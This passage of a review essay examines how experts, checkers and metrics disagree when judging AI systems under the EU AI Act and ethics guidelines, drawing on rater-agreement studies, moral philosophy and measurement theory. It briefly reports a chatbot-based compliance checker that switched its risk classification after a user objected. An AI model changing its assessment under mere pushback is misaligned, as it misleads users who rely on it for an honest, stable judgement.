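
For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including hiring and credit-scoring tools. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance with a particular article of the AI Act and the rest towards a breach. Six people with legal training, some students and some qualified lawyers, attended a training session on the Act. Three of them then scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high).

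Alpha was 0.65. Because the excerpts ranged from good to bad, this figure is much more informative about the assessors than the near-zero values for TERE4AI. The assessors could broadly tell compliant from non-compliant documentation, but Marino and colleagues consider the agreement too low for strong conclusions. In the worst case, on risk management for a credit-scoring system, the three assessors gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. A company that consulted only one of them could have heard either that its system almost certainly complied or that it almost certainly did not.

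Much of the disagreement was about strictness. Two of the six assessors leaned in opposite directions, one by about 0.9 of a point towards non-compliance and the other by 0.6 towards compliance. Without them alpha would have been 0.79, but Marino and colleagues kept everyone's scores to avoid choosing assessors after seeing the results. An organisation can't easily make that correction, because it seldom knows whether the assessor it hired is strict or lenient. Assessors could also flag a judgement as difficult, but few did, so the flags were not much help either.

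Assessors disagreed most, on average, over the articles on data governance and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, although evidence might be expected to settle technical questions more easily than others. The Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and documentation can include a credit-scoring system's error rate without establishing whether that rate is appropriate.

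Experienced lawyers produced similar figures in a different task. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, hired three licensed attorneys with six to ten years of practice in several jurisdictions to provide judgements for testing a compliance tool. The attorneys compared 18 articles from the AI Act and California's consumer privacy law with 18 sections of model cards, short standardised descriptions of AI systems. They scored each of the 324 combinations from 0 to 5 on how relevant the section was to the article, and again on how far it departed from what the article requires.

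The three attorneys' intraclass correlation was 0.59 for violations and 0.64 for relevance. Roughly 60% of the variation in scores, by this estimate, came from real differences between the items, and the rest came from differences between the raters and noise. The attorneys differed noticeably even on relevance, the preliminary question of whether a passage has anything to do with a given rule. Three people hired through a freelancing platform can't represent the profession, but their experience makes it harder to attribute the disagreement in the AIReg-Bench study to the inexperience of its students.

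### Classifying the law and the systems

Assessors agree somewhat better when they only have to sort items into a few defined categories. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 separate requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted these into three categories: those that address a risk specific to AI, those that require a process, and those that require a document. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69.

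Raters agreed more on some categories than on others. Kappa was 0.73 for documentation, which is fairly simple to recognise, and 0.61 for AI-specific risks. At least one rater saw an AI-specific risk in 44 of the requirements, but only 27 ended up in that category after a vote weighted by the raters' confidence. Even the opening rule of the article on risk management can be classified in two ways, because it requires providers to establish a risk management system, which is a process, and also to document it.

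This result is probably close to the best one can expect, because the raters worked at the same institution and practised on 21 of the requirements, and the researchers revised the instructions until agreement on those 21 passed a set level. The 87 requirements in the result include those 21. As Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues point out, agreement within such a group shows that people can apply the instructions consistently, but not that the resulting categories are correct.

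Classifying a system matters more in practice than classifying a sentence, because the risk level determines which duties apply. The five TERE4AI experts classified two systems. All of them judged the hiring tool to be high-risk, in line with the Act, which explicitly mentions recruitment. The other system outlines structures in medical scans and also predicts a patient's body statistics. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited, and one couldn't tell. Two of them said the documentation did not support applying the rule on sorting people by biometric data, which had decided TERE4AI's own classification. The researchers had chosen this system because the deciding fact was open to dispute, so the split doesn't indicate how often experts disagree about ordinary cases. It does show that one disputed fact can determine whether a company may sell a system, since high-risk systems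 are allowed if they meet the requirements and prohibited ones are not.

People without legal training have trouble earlier in the process. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire that assigns an AI system a risk level under the Act. They watched 11 employees of a very large industrial company use it for systems from their own work, then recorded how 67 others used it without an observer. Some of the first group were unsure whether their software counted as an "AI system". Others struggled with "safety component", which the Act defines differently from the EU's machinery regulation, so an engineer who knows one definition may unknowingly misapply the other. On the questions about prohibited practices, several people considered how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result.

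In the larger group, 21 of the 67 participants said they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws already require an outside body to check the system. Answering it can take detailed knowledge of some of the 20 laws that the Act lists. The study explains how two colleagues could classify the same system differently, but it has no figure for how often they would, because its participants were assessing different systems.

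An organisation that uses an automated checker still relies on somebody's interpretation of the law, as Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found when they examined 12 checkers in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. One checker classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification". Another asked specifically about real-time remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is much closer to what the Act prohibits. A private company could therefore describe its biometric system in the same way to both checkers and get different results.

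A checker built on a chatbot can even give different answers about the same system. In response to the same prompt, one checker classified a system as prohibited when the checker ran on the language model GPT-4o, and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. High-risk was the right answer in both cases, according to Tao and colleagues, but a user with a worse argument might have been just as successful in changing the answer. These are individual examples, and the study doesn't measure how often the 12 checkers contradict each other. The checkers also vary greatly in what they cover. Ten deal with prohibited practices and with the classification of high-risk systems, but only four or five deal with each of the detailed requirements that a high-risk system must meet.

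### Which values people think of

All these assessors started from a text that somebody else had written. People who write requirements from scratch must first decide which values are at stake, and their answers vary a great deal. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann had 71 trainee IT professionals in a master's programme look for the values affected by one of three products. Twenty-four worked alone on a smart teddy bear, 12 worked alone on an app for bicycle couriers, and 35 worked mostly in pairs on a platform for online medical consultations.

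The trainees had about six hours of teaching on three ethical theories, then applied each to their product. For utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, they listed the benefits and harms of widespread use. For virtue ethics, which is about good character, they described how the product might change the people affected by it. For deontology, which is about duties, they asked which of their own principles they would want as a universal law, and whether the product would support or damage those principles. The trainees produced 1,471 ideas. Two researchers coded these and found 113 different values and virtues.

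The choice of theory affected which values trainees noticed. For the teddy bear, 13 of the 24 trainees named privacy when they considered consequences, and 15 did when they considered duties. When they considered character, fewer than one in five named privacy, and kindness and courage came up most often. Trainees also differed when they applied the same theory to the same product. Knowledge and education came closest to consensus, with 20 of the 24 naming them under consequences. Eleven did not mention privacy at that stage, even though the toy is networked and talks with children.

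These numbers don't measure disagreement in the way alpha does, because a trainee who didn't mention privacy might well have agreed that it mattered if asked. All the trainees also worked through the theories in the same order, with duties last, so the order may explain part of the difference between the theories. And the participants were students, who may miss things that experienced designers would see. Still, an omission at this stage is hard to repair later. If nobody on a project thinks of privacy, nobody writes a requirement for it, and even assessors who agree perfectly will be checking an incomplete list. Fixed lists such as the seven key requirements help prevent such omissions, although the trainees also found many values that these lists leave out.

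Even deciding which value an idea expresses takes judgement. The two coders independently labelled the trainees' ideas with a detailed codebook, and their kappa was 0.69 for the teddy bear and 0.65 for the courier app. They settled their differences by discussion.

### Comparing the tasks

| Study | Task | Assessors | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednar and Spiekermann | Name the values at stake | 71 trainees | 3 products | 13 of 24 named privacy for the teddy bear under consequences |
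| Tokas and colleagues | Complete ALTAI | 3 analysts, and 2 employees working together | 1 recommender | Transparency from 0 to about 4 |
| *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* | Rate generated requirements | 5 experts | 37 requirements | Alpha from −0.13 to 0.16 |
| Yang and colleagues | Score relevance and violations | 3 attorneys | 324 combinations | Intraclass correlation 0.64 and 0.59 |
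| Marino and colleagues | Judge compliance | 6 people with legal training, 3 per excerpt | 120 excerpts | Alpha 0.65 |
| Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues | Sort legal requirements | 4 raters | 87 requirements | Kappa 0.69 |

Assessors seem to differ most when the question is broad and they have to supply much of the answer themselves, as in naming values or scoring the transparency of a whole system. They differ less when they compare a particular text with a rule, and least when they sort single requirements into three defined categories. The pattern is plausible but rests on comparisons between studies that differ in other ways. The raters who agreed most had similar backgrounds and had practised together, while the assessors of the recommender lacked basic documents. No study gave the same people both a broad task and a narrow one.

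The coefficients are not interchangeable, and researchers describe similar values differently. Yang and colleagues call 0.59 moderate to strong, and Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues count anything from 0.61 as substantial, while Marino and colleagues are cautious about 0.65. The studies that calculated a coefficient for assessors used only three to six people, so two who lean in opposite directions can change the result considerably, as happened in the AIReg-Bench study.

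None of the studies has an authoritative set of correct answers. Tao and colleagues come nearest, because they wrote scenarios to fit particular categories of the Act, but they say that they did not establish the legal truth for every result. Marino and colleagues report that in 2025 no court had yet interpreted the Act and the technical standards meant to clarify it were unfinished, so they used the median score as their reference, as did Yang and colleagues. A median is a sensible substitute, but it always reflects the majority view. In the credit-scoring case the median was 5, and the person who gave the 1 may have seen a problem that the other two missed.

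## What expert disagreement shows, and who should decide

Two assessors may score the same system differently because one lacks information or has made a mistake, or because they interpret a word differently or give different weight to the same values. The scores alone do not show which reason applies. Better documents, training or discussion can remove some of these differences, but not all.

### Four sources of disagreement

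A medical device can illustrate all four. Brusseau (2020), in *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation*, describes how he and other philosophers, engineers and doctors assessed a device already in use. Its software analyses recordings of a patient's heartbeat and shows red or green, depending on the risk of impending coronary disease.

The manufacturer had trained the software on data from a limited area, and the data did not always include patients' gender or race. An assessor can therefore only guess whether the device works equally well for everyone. Test results for each group would show whether it does. If those results already exist, better documentation is enough.

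Wording caused a different problem. Brusseau's team used the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and found that false alarms could go under more than one heading. A false alarm harms autonomy if a healthy patient gives up exercise for fear of a heart attack, and it harms society if the health service pays for needless tests. Two assessors could agree fully about the false alarms and still give different scores for autonomy. A clearer instruction or a short conversation would remove that difference.

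Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 users are at real risk, and that the device gives a red result to 90% of them but also to 10% of the other 980. That makes 18 red results for people who are at risk and 98 for people who aren't. An assessor might take "90%" to mean that nine in ten red results are correct, when the true share is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. Training helps prevent this mistake, and a colleague can point it out.

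Two doctors who understand these invented figures may still disagree about whether 18 warnings are worth 98 false alarms. One may think that saving a life justifies almost any number of needless tests, while the other gives more weight to the harm that tests and anxiety do to healthy people. More documents won't settle this, and discussion may not either, though it may change someone's mind or show that the two are closer than they thought.

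Brusseau makes a similar distinction between practical tensions, which more data, money or time can resolve, and theoretical ones, which cannot be resolved. He calls the conflict between privacy and personalised diagnosis theoretical, because a diagnosis tailored to one patient needs information about that patient. This conflict may be less fixed than he suggests, since a service might be able to analyse a patient's data while it stays encrypted.

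Real disagreements often have several sources. If tests showed that the device worked less well for some races, the team would have the missing information but would face a new question of value. Brusseau describes a strict view, that people it works well for should wait until it works for everyone, and a flexible view, that they may use it while the company gathers more data.

Agreement after discussion doesn't prove that people now weigh values in the same way. Brusseau's team debated without reaching firm conclusions until each member filled in a short form that assigned every problem to one heading. He admits that the team lost nuances this way, but the alternative seemed to be endless discussion.

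### Does disagreement mean there is no right requirement?

Sextus Empiricus, an ancient sceptic, observed that what one person thinks good another thinks bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites this as an early example of an argument that philosophers still discuss. Applied to AI, the argument would be that experts disagree about what fairness requires, so there is no right requirement.

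Expert disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no right answer. People often disagree about questions that have one, such as what share of red results is correct. That conclusion also requires the premise that informed and careful experts would agree if there were a right answer.

Sneddon (2009) sets out a stronger version of the argument, which compares ethics with science. Scientists from very different cultures can typically agree when they assess explanations, which is a reason to think science describes something real. Ethics lacks this kind of agreement. But the comparison at most removes one reason for believing in objective moral answers, and doesn't show that there are no such answers. Philosophers also disagree about whether the argument works, so anyone who thinks lasting expert disagreement rules out a right answer would have to say that this question has no right answer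 either.

Even if there is no single right requirement, some can still be wrong, as the rules for hen cages showed.

People with different views of morality explain the two experts' disagreement about the shortlist differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral realists believe in moral truths that are independent of human practices and thinking. A realist can say that at least one of the experts is mistaken, even if nobody can yet tell which. Enoch (2009), in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?*, examines a range of arguments against realism and finds that disagreement plays only a minor role in the serious ones. Realists can also accept that some details have no single right answer. They might consider it objectively wrong to ignore differences between groups, yet regard thresholds of 0.75 and 0.8 as equally good.

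Some moral realists explain away disagreements by saying that both sides share the same values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, rejects one such explanation. That explanation would also fit the shortlist poorly, because the two experts had the same figures and disagreed about what employers owe to whom.

A value pluralist thinks there are many genuine values and more than one reasonable way to rank them. On this view, both experts may be right that their requirement protects something worthwhile, and the employer gives something up whichever it chooses. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021) stress in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* that not every choice is acceptable. People who choose against a value should have reasons, and should recognise that what they are giving up still matters. Rudschies and her colleagues would also reject a principle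 proposed purely out of self-interest.

For a relativist, a moral claim is true or false only relative to some standard, such as that of a culture or a person. Tersman (2026) points out in *Notes to Moral Disagreement* that a relativist could say the same moral sentence has different truth conditions for different speakers. In that case, an expert who calls the shortlist fair and another who calls it unfair may not be contradicting each other. But the employer still has to draw up a single shortlist, and relativism doesn't determine whose standard it should use. A relativist can still call some requirements mistaken, because people can misapply the standard they have chosen.

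### Essentially contested concepts

Mittelstadt describes fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts". The term comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which describes an imaginary championship in a game rather like skittles, without points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. The supporters all admire the same earlier team and want to carry on its way of playing, but they disagree about which feature of its play mattered most.

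In Gallie's account, an essentially contested concept meets seven conditions:

- People use it to express approval of some achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
- New circumstances may change what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their criteria.
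- All sides accept the authority of a common example or tradition.
- Competition between them plausibly helps to sustain or develop what they admire in it.

Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones, where people use one word for two things and could stop arguing once they noticed.

One of his examples is social justice, which some people understand as giving individuals what they merit, and others as cooperating and sharing the results so that everyone who takes part can have a worthwhile life. The dispute about the shortlist is roughly similar. One expert asks what the employer owes qualified applicants, and the other asks how a society shares out its opportunities.

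Gallie thought that no argument could settle such disputes but that they could still be rational. An especially good performance by the fast team may win over a wavering supporter of another team, and may persuade that team's loyal supporters that their own side has to improve. In the same way, the expert who wants similar selection rates may keep his view after learning how many unqualified people the tool would have to select. But he then has a reason to look for a better way to reach his goal, such as advertising the job more widely.

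Gallie's label "essentially contested" fits some parts of AI ethics better than others. Lawyers, statisticians and philosophers don't obviously share one model of fair treatment, and Gallie accepts that rivalry can sometimes frustrate the activity it was supposed to improve. A metric also isn't contested in his sense once people have defined it. They can agree on the definition of a selection-rate ratio, for example, and still disagree about whether it measures fairness.

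Mittelstadt argues that the openness of contested concepts can let people adapt a requirement to its context, but can also hide a disagreement of principle until somebody has to write the requirement. Doctors face similar problems, but they have a common aim, the patient's health, and they have ethics committees, precedents and codes that the profession has revised over a long time. AI developers have no equivalent, so they specify these concepts as they see fit. Mittelstadt thinks this will almost certainly produce conflicting requirements.

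### Moral expertise and the right to decide

If several requirements are defensible, moral experts could choose among them. Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, argues that such experts are possible, against philosophers who denied that their profession had special insight into right and wrong. Gilbert Ryle, for example, had argued that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, so the honest man isn't an expert at anything. Singer replies that caring isn't enough when values conflict, as when someone overpaid by a wealthy man wonders whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief. To decide well, people need to gather information, combine it with their moral views and watch for bias. Someone who knows the relevant concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

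This claim is modest, since experts can do better on average and still disagree with one another. Much of the advantage Singer describes also comes from time and factual knowledge, so an assessor of heart monitors may gain more from understanding false alarms than from reading more moral theory.

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects four common arguments against moral expertise, including the one based on extreme disagreement among philosophers. His own argument is that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know how to use. He adds that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reason not to want others to defer to them. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, disputes the argument from common-sense morality. Davis, in *How Applied Should Applied Ethics Be?*, says the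 contributors to this debate all treated moral expertise partly as authority to tell people what to do.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. He excludes some views, such as the belief that one race may rule others, but many of the remaining views would still reject any particular group's claim to know best.

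Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If only fairness mattered, a government could toss a coin instead of holding a vote, since that also gives everyone an equal chance of influencing the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where a verdict can bind people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better justification than "because there are more of us", if it is true. But people who disagree about fairness usually also disagree about who knows best. *Authority and Expertise* makes a similar point about pluralistic societies, where citizens may have reason to follow different experts, or none.

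*Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019) gives experts a larger role. It starts from a dispute between Joseph Raz and Stephen Darwall. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if its directives help people do what they already have reason to do. Darwall answers that a financial expert may know how you should save for retirement without having authority over you. Raz concedes that expertise isn't enough for authority, but thinks it counts when people also need to coordinate or to settle an indeterminate boundary. A threshold of 0.8 is such a boundary. Nothing makes 0.8 fair and 0.79 unfair, but a common number lets employers know what to aim for.

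Peter concludes that expertise can be a basis for political authority. But political questions are often so complex that people have good grounds to contest a claim to expertise, and decision-makers then need to be accountable to those they decide for. She is writing about governments, but the distinction between contestable and uncontested expertise is also useful for AI requirements. A statistician can reasonably expect others to accept her calculation of a selection rate, but she has no comparable claim to decide whether qualified people should lose their places to bring two rates closer together.

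### Ethics or politics?

Some critics object to calling such choices "ethical" at all. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, argue that companies set up ethics boards and publish guidelines to prevent or weaken regulation. Following the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, they regard every consensus as a temporary product of power that leaves someone out. Companies can hide this by presenting their values as self-evident. Delacroix and Wagner also complain that the public hears a lot about whom a driverless car should hit in an unavoidable crash, when a more pressing question is why regulators let Uber test poorly developed cars on public roads.

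Calling a decision "technical" can hide a political choice in the same way. When an engineer types 0.8 into a settings file, the number may determine who gets an interview, even though it looks like a software detail.

Rudschies and her colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of principles depends on who is choosing. They analysed 40 sets of AI guidelines from 2016 to 2019. The table gives the number that mention each principle, worked out from their percentages:

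| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Expert groups (14) | Private actors (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Other researchers had looked for "core" principles by counting how often each one appears. By that count, freedom falls just short of a majority, appearing in 19 of 40 guidelines. Among the public and expert guidelines alone, it appears in 19 of 28, or 68%. The private guidelines tended to favour principles that the law already covers or that have technical solutions. Rudschies and colleagues suspect self-interest, though counting how often principles appear can't establish motives. Five of the private guidelines endorse human rights in general, which include freedom.

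Even if the choice is political, someone competent still has to draft the requirement and catch conflicting demands before they become a rule. Suppose a public meeting demanded that the ranking tool give qualified applicants from both groups the same chance of selection, select the same share of each group, and never select an unqualified person. Because the groups contain different shares of qualified applicants, only a tool that selected nobody could satisfy all three demands.

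Delacroix and Wagner accept that professionals are needed, and take British medicine as their model. Under a long-standing legal test, a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. Critics objected that this let the profession judge itself. Delacroix and Wagner want professional bodies to work out standards with laypeople, within legal limits, and to be willing to expel members who break those standards. They cite mental health tribunals, which review prolonged detention and must include lay members. They leave the question of whether this approach would work for AI to empirical research.

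Experts should take part because requirements need competent drafters, but that doesn't show that experts should make the final decision. They can calculate who gains and who loses under each threshold, and leave the choice to someone accountable to those people. This division of labour is imperfect, because whoever draws up the options can leave one out.

### The costs and uses of variation

When assessors disagree, the people affected by a tool may be treated unequally. Two employers might use the same tool to rank applicants but hire different assessors. One assessor might demand changes that protect applicants with disabilities, while the other passes the tool as it is. An applicant's protection then depends on which assessor the employer hired. Scores also become hard to compare, because a buyer who sees a 4 for one tool and a 3 for another can't tell whether the first tool is better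 or its assessor was more generous.

Companies could also exploit the variation by choosing a lenient assessor. Suppose a company can approach three assessors, and each has a 20% chance of passing its system. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because assessors tend to notice the same obvious faults. But a company that can withhold unfavourable results benefits from disagreement even if assessors are right on average. The studies of assessors show that some are stricter than others, but not how often companies take advantage of this.

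Disagreement can also reveal assumptions and harms that a single assessor would miss. The headings that confused Brusseau's team also led its members to notice two separate effects of false alarms, on patients' lives and on public spending. When members tried the device themselves, the stark division between red and green results made them ask what level of risk red implied, and whether some patients would be better off not knowing. The company added an intermediate yellow result, though Brusseau wonders whether that helps or makes the problem worse. Gallie thought people who recognise a concept as essentially contested will see rival uses as having "permanent potential critical value" for their own.

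Expert disagreement is most useful while people are still deciding what to require, because a dissenting view can then change the rule for everyone. Once assessors are applying a requirement to particular systems, differences between them mostly mean that similar cases get different results. Even then, a lone low score may point to a fault in the requirement. If an organisation records the dissenter's reasons as well as the average score, it can consider those reasons when it next revises the requirement.

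## What measurable criteria capture and miss

An employer can't observe human oversight directly, so it infers how good the oversight is from other observations. These include how often recruiters overrule the tool that ranks job applicants, how long they spend on each application, and how they describe the tool when asked.

Measurement in AI ethics usually depends on this kind of inference, as Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They took the idea from the social sciences, where researchers measure unobservable concepts, called constructs, such as socioeconomic status. To measure a construct, people have to assume a link between it and something observable. An employer might assume, for example, that attentive recruiters overrule the tool more often than inattentive ones. If the assumption is false, the employer can count every override correctly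 and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Once people have a number, they easily forget the assumption behind it. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) credits Jacobs and Wallach with showing that common fairness metrics often conflate the concept of fairness with how it is measured. An employer that defines fairness as a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 makes this mistake, because it can no longer ask whether a tool with a ratio of 0.8 is fair.

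### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is how far a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. No single test establishes it, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence. Suppose the employer measures human oversight by the override share, the percentage of the tool's recommendations that a recruiter overrules:

| Kind of validity | Question | For the override share |
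|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since overruling a tool is an act of oversight |
| Content | Does it cover the whole concept? | No, because oversight also includes understanding the tool and being able to stop it |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same concept? | Recruiters with a higher share should also notice more of the errors that the employer plants as a test |
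| Discriminant | Does it stay separate from other concepts? | No, because the share also rises when the tool gets worse |
| Predictive | Does it relate to outcomes that the concept should affect? | A higher share should go with fewer wrongly rejected applicants |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Recruiters may start to overrule the tool just to raise their share |

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, even if it doesn't measure what it is meant to. Two auditors who count the overrides in the same log will get the same number, so the override share is almost perfectly reliable, but that is no evidence that it measures oversight. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* likewise says that matching scores from its experts and a language model did not show that they had measured the intended construct.

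However, poor reliability limits validity. When assessors rate one recommender's transparency anywhere from 0 to about 4, their ratings can't all be good measurements of the same thing.

### What a low override share means

The override share depends on the tool as well as the recruiter:

override share = (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those overruled) + (share that are right × share of those overruled).

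Suppose three recruiters each review 1,000 recommendations and overrule 18:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overruled | Right ones overruled | Override share | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive recruiter | 20 | 18 | 0 | 1.8% | 2 |
| Poor tool, inattentive recruiter | 180 | 18 | 0 | 1.8% | 162 |
| Good tool, recruiter who favours friends | 20 | 0 | 18 | 1.8% | 38 |

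The attentive recruiter catches 90% of the errors and the inattentive one catches 10%, yet both have an override share of 1.8%. The recruiter who favours friends has the same share, even though intervening makes things worse.

A high share of overruled recommendations is just as ambiguous. An attentive recruiter with the poor tool would overrule 162 of the 180 wrong recommendations, or 16.2% of all recommendations. A recruiter who distrusts the good tool would reach the same share by overruling 18 wrong recommendations and 144 right ones.

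Researchers also use the opposite measure, the acceptance rate, which records how often people follow an AI system's suggestions. Rismani and colleagues list it among the signs that users may rely on the system too much. All three recruiters have an acceptance rate of 98.2%. Treating that rate as a sign of over-reliance would correctly flag the inattentive recruiter but also wrongly flag the attentive one.

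The employer could get a better measure by planting 20 recommendations it knows are wrong. The attentive recruiter would catch about 18 of them and the inattentive one about two. This measures attention much more directly, but it covers only the kinds of errors the employer thought to plant, and recruiters may look harder if they suspect a test. It also doesn't show whether a recruiter who notices an error has the authority to act on it.

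### Values that drop out

If nobody has a good measure for a value, people may stop checking it. The links between the AI Act's obligations and the seven key requirements in the tool TERE4AI look like an example. Only two of the 537 accepted links are to societal and environmental well-being. Of the 250 requirements the tool generated for its two test systems, 141 were linked to accountability and two to well-being. One language model proposed the links and another accepted them, and no expert has validated the full set. When experts saw the two requirements linked to well-being, a majority rejected the link for one of them.

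However, the Act itself contains few obligations of this kind. Article 95 leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct, so a tool that extracts obligations from the Act should find little about it. The low count therefore reflects a choice by legislators and is poor evidence that well-being cannot be measured. Environmental effects are among the easier ones to quantify. Rismani and colleagues found 17 measures of sustainability, 15 of which covered the whole system, for example by estimating its total energy consumption. A company that treats the Act as its complete list of requirements will still leave out most of this value.

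The wider research literature is better evidence that some values lack measures. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them under 11 ethical principles. About 90% of the measures concerned just four principles: fairness (367), transparency (167), privacy (112) and trust (84). The other seven, which include dignity, solidarity and responsibility, had 79 in total. The measures of societal harm covered only lack of information about AI systems and environmental damage, not cultural, economic or political harm.

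In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) found a similar imbalance across the EU's seven key requirements. Fairness had the most developed quantitative criteria, while they could offer only starting points for the other six.

A low count of measures doesn't necessarily mean that a value is neglected. Researchers have invented many fairness metrics partly because they disagree about fairness, whereas one electricity meter may be enough to measure energy use. Both reviews also concentrated on AI research, so they could easily have missed the methods sociologists or labour inspectors use to assess economic harm or working conditions.

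Values can also go unreported when people know how to measure them. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products build. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed one) on seven kinds of social impact. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Each quarter includes few models, but the decline is clear over the whole period. Developers still knew how to estimate emissions, but an employee of one company said in an interview that the environment was "a touchy subject" on which firms avoid looking bad by reporting nothing.

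Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues put this down partly to a lack of reliable methods. Such methods may be lacking for psychological harm, but anyone with access to the payroll can count wages and hours. Outsiders can't, because they don't know how many people a developer employed, in which countries and for which tasks. Another interviewee said that companies often run only the evaluations that help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulators. Some information is therefore missing because companies are unwilling to measure it, even though they could.

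### Measures that capture part of a value

Even when a value has a measure, the measure may cover only part of it. One privacy measure, the K-value, is the size of the smallest group of people in a dataset who share the same identifying details. If a hospital's dataset has a K-value of 5, every patient shares those details with at least four others, which makes individuals hard to pick out. The K-value is useful if privacy means secrecy, but not if it means control over one's data, because a dataset can have a high K-value even if no patient agreed to be in it.

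Transparency measures have a similar problem. A fidelity score estimates how well an explanation matches the model by hiding the features identified as important and recording how much the model's performance drops. Some researchers instead ask people whether they understand how the system reached its decision. An employer who uses only the fidelity score will miss explanations that applicants can't understand, and one who only asks people whether they understand will miss explanations that are easy to follow but false.

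Most of the measures that Rismani and colleagues found concern the technical parts of a system. They assigned 453 to the model, 337 to its output, 201 to users' interaction with the output, and 128 to the data, with some measures counted more than once. Of the 367 fairness measures, 321 assess the model or its output. The main exception is trust, where 81 of 84 measures assess how people interact with the output.

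None of the 257 papers traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. The HONEST score, for example, measures the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content, but not how those completions affect the people who read them. Such scores may still predict harm, but none of the papers tested whether they do. Harms that arise from how organisations use a system are even harder to detect from these measurements.

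Only 213 of the 791 measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed where to set the threshold. Many of the criteria required equality between groups, which real systems seldom achieve, so practitioners use rules of thumb, such as a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8. For transparency, a criterion might require good explanations to be "stable", which leaves the assessor to decide how much variation to tolerate.

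Most of the measures also assess a system at a single moment. Apart from a few papers on energy and emissions, the literature contained little on how to monitor a system over time. An employer who tests a ranking tool in January can't tell from that result how the tool will perform in June, after applicants have worked out which phrases raise their ranking.

The review's database search ended with papers from August 2023, so it misses much of the current work on evaluating language models. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting measures by hazard and harm involved interpretation. The review covers measures that researchers proposed, and companies may use others in private.

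Company reports are uneven in a different way. Reuel and colleagues found that companies report most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. One interviewee said sensitive content is easier to define and measure than other social impacts, and another said companies worry about their reputation. Readers of a release report will therefore learn more about the sensitive content a model might produce than about which people it might disadvantage.

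Outside evaluators provided much more detail than developers. Reuel and colleagues also examined 248 sources published after models came out, most of them by third parties. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 out of 3, compared with 0.77 for the developers' release reports. This gap is somewhat inflated because the researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of particular social impacts. Those papers were bound to evaluate at least one, whereas a release report could score zero on all seven.

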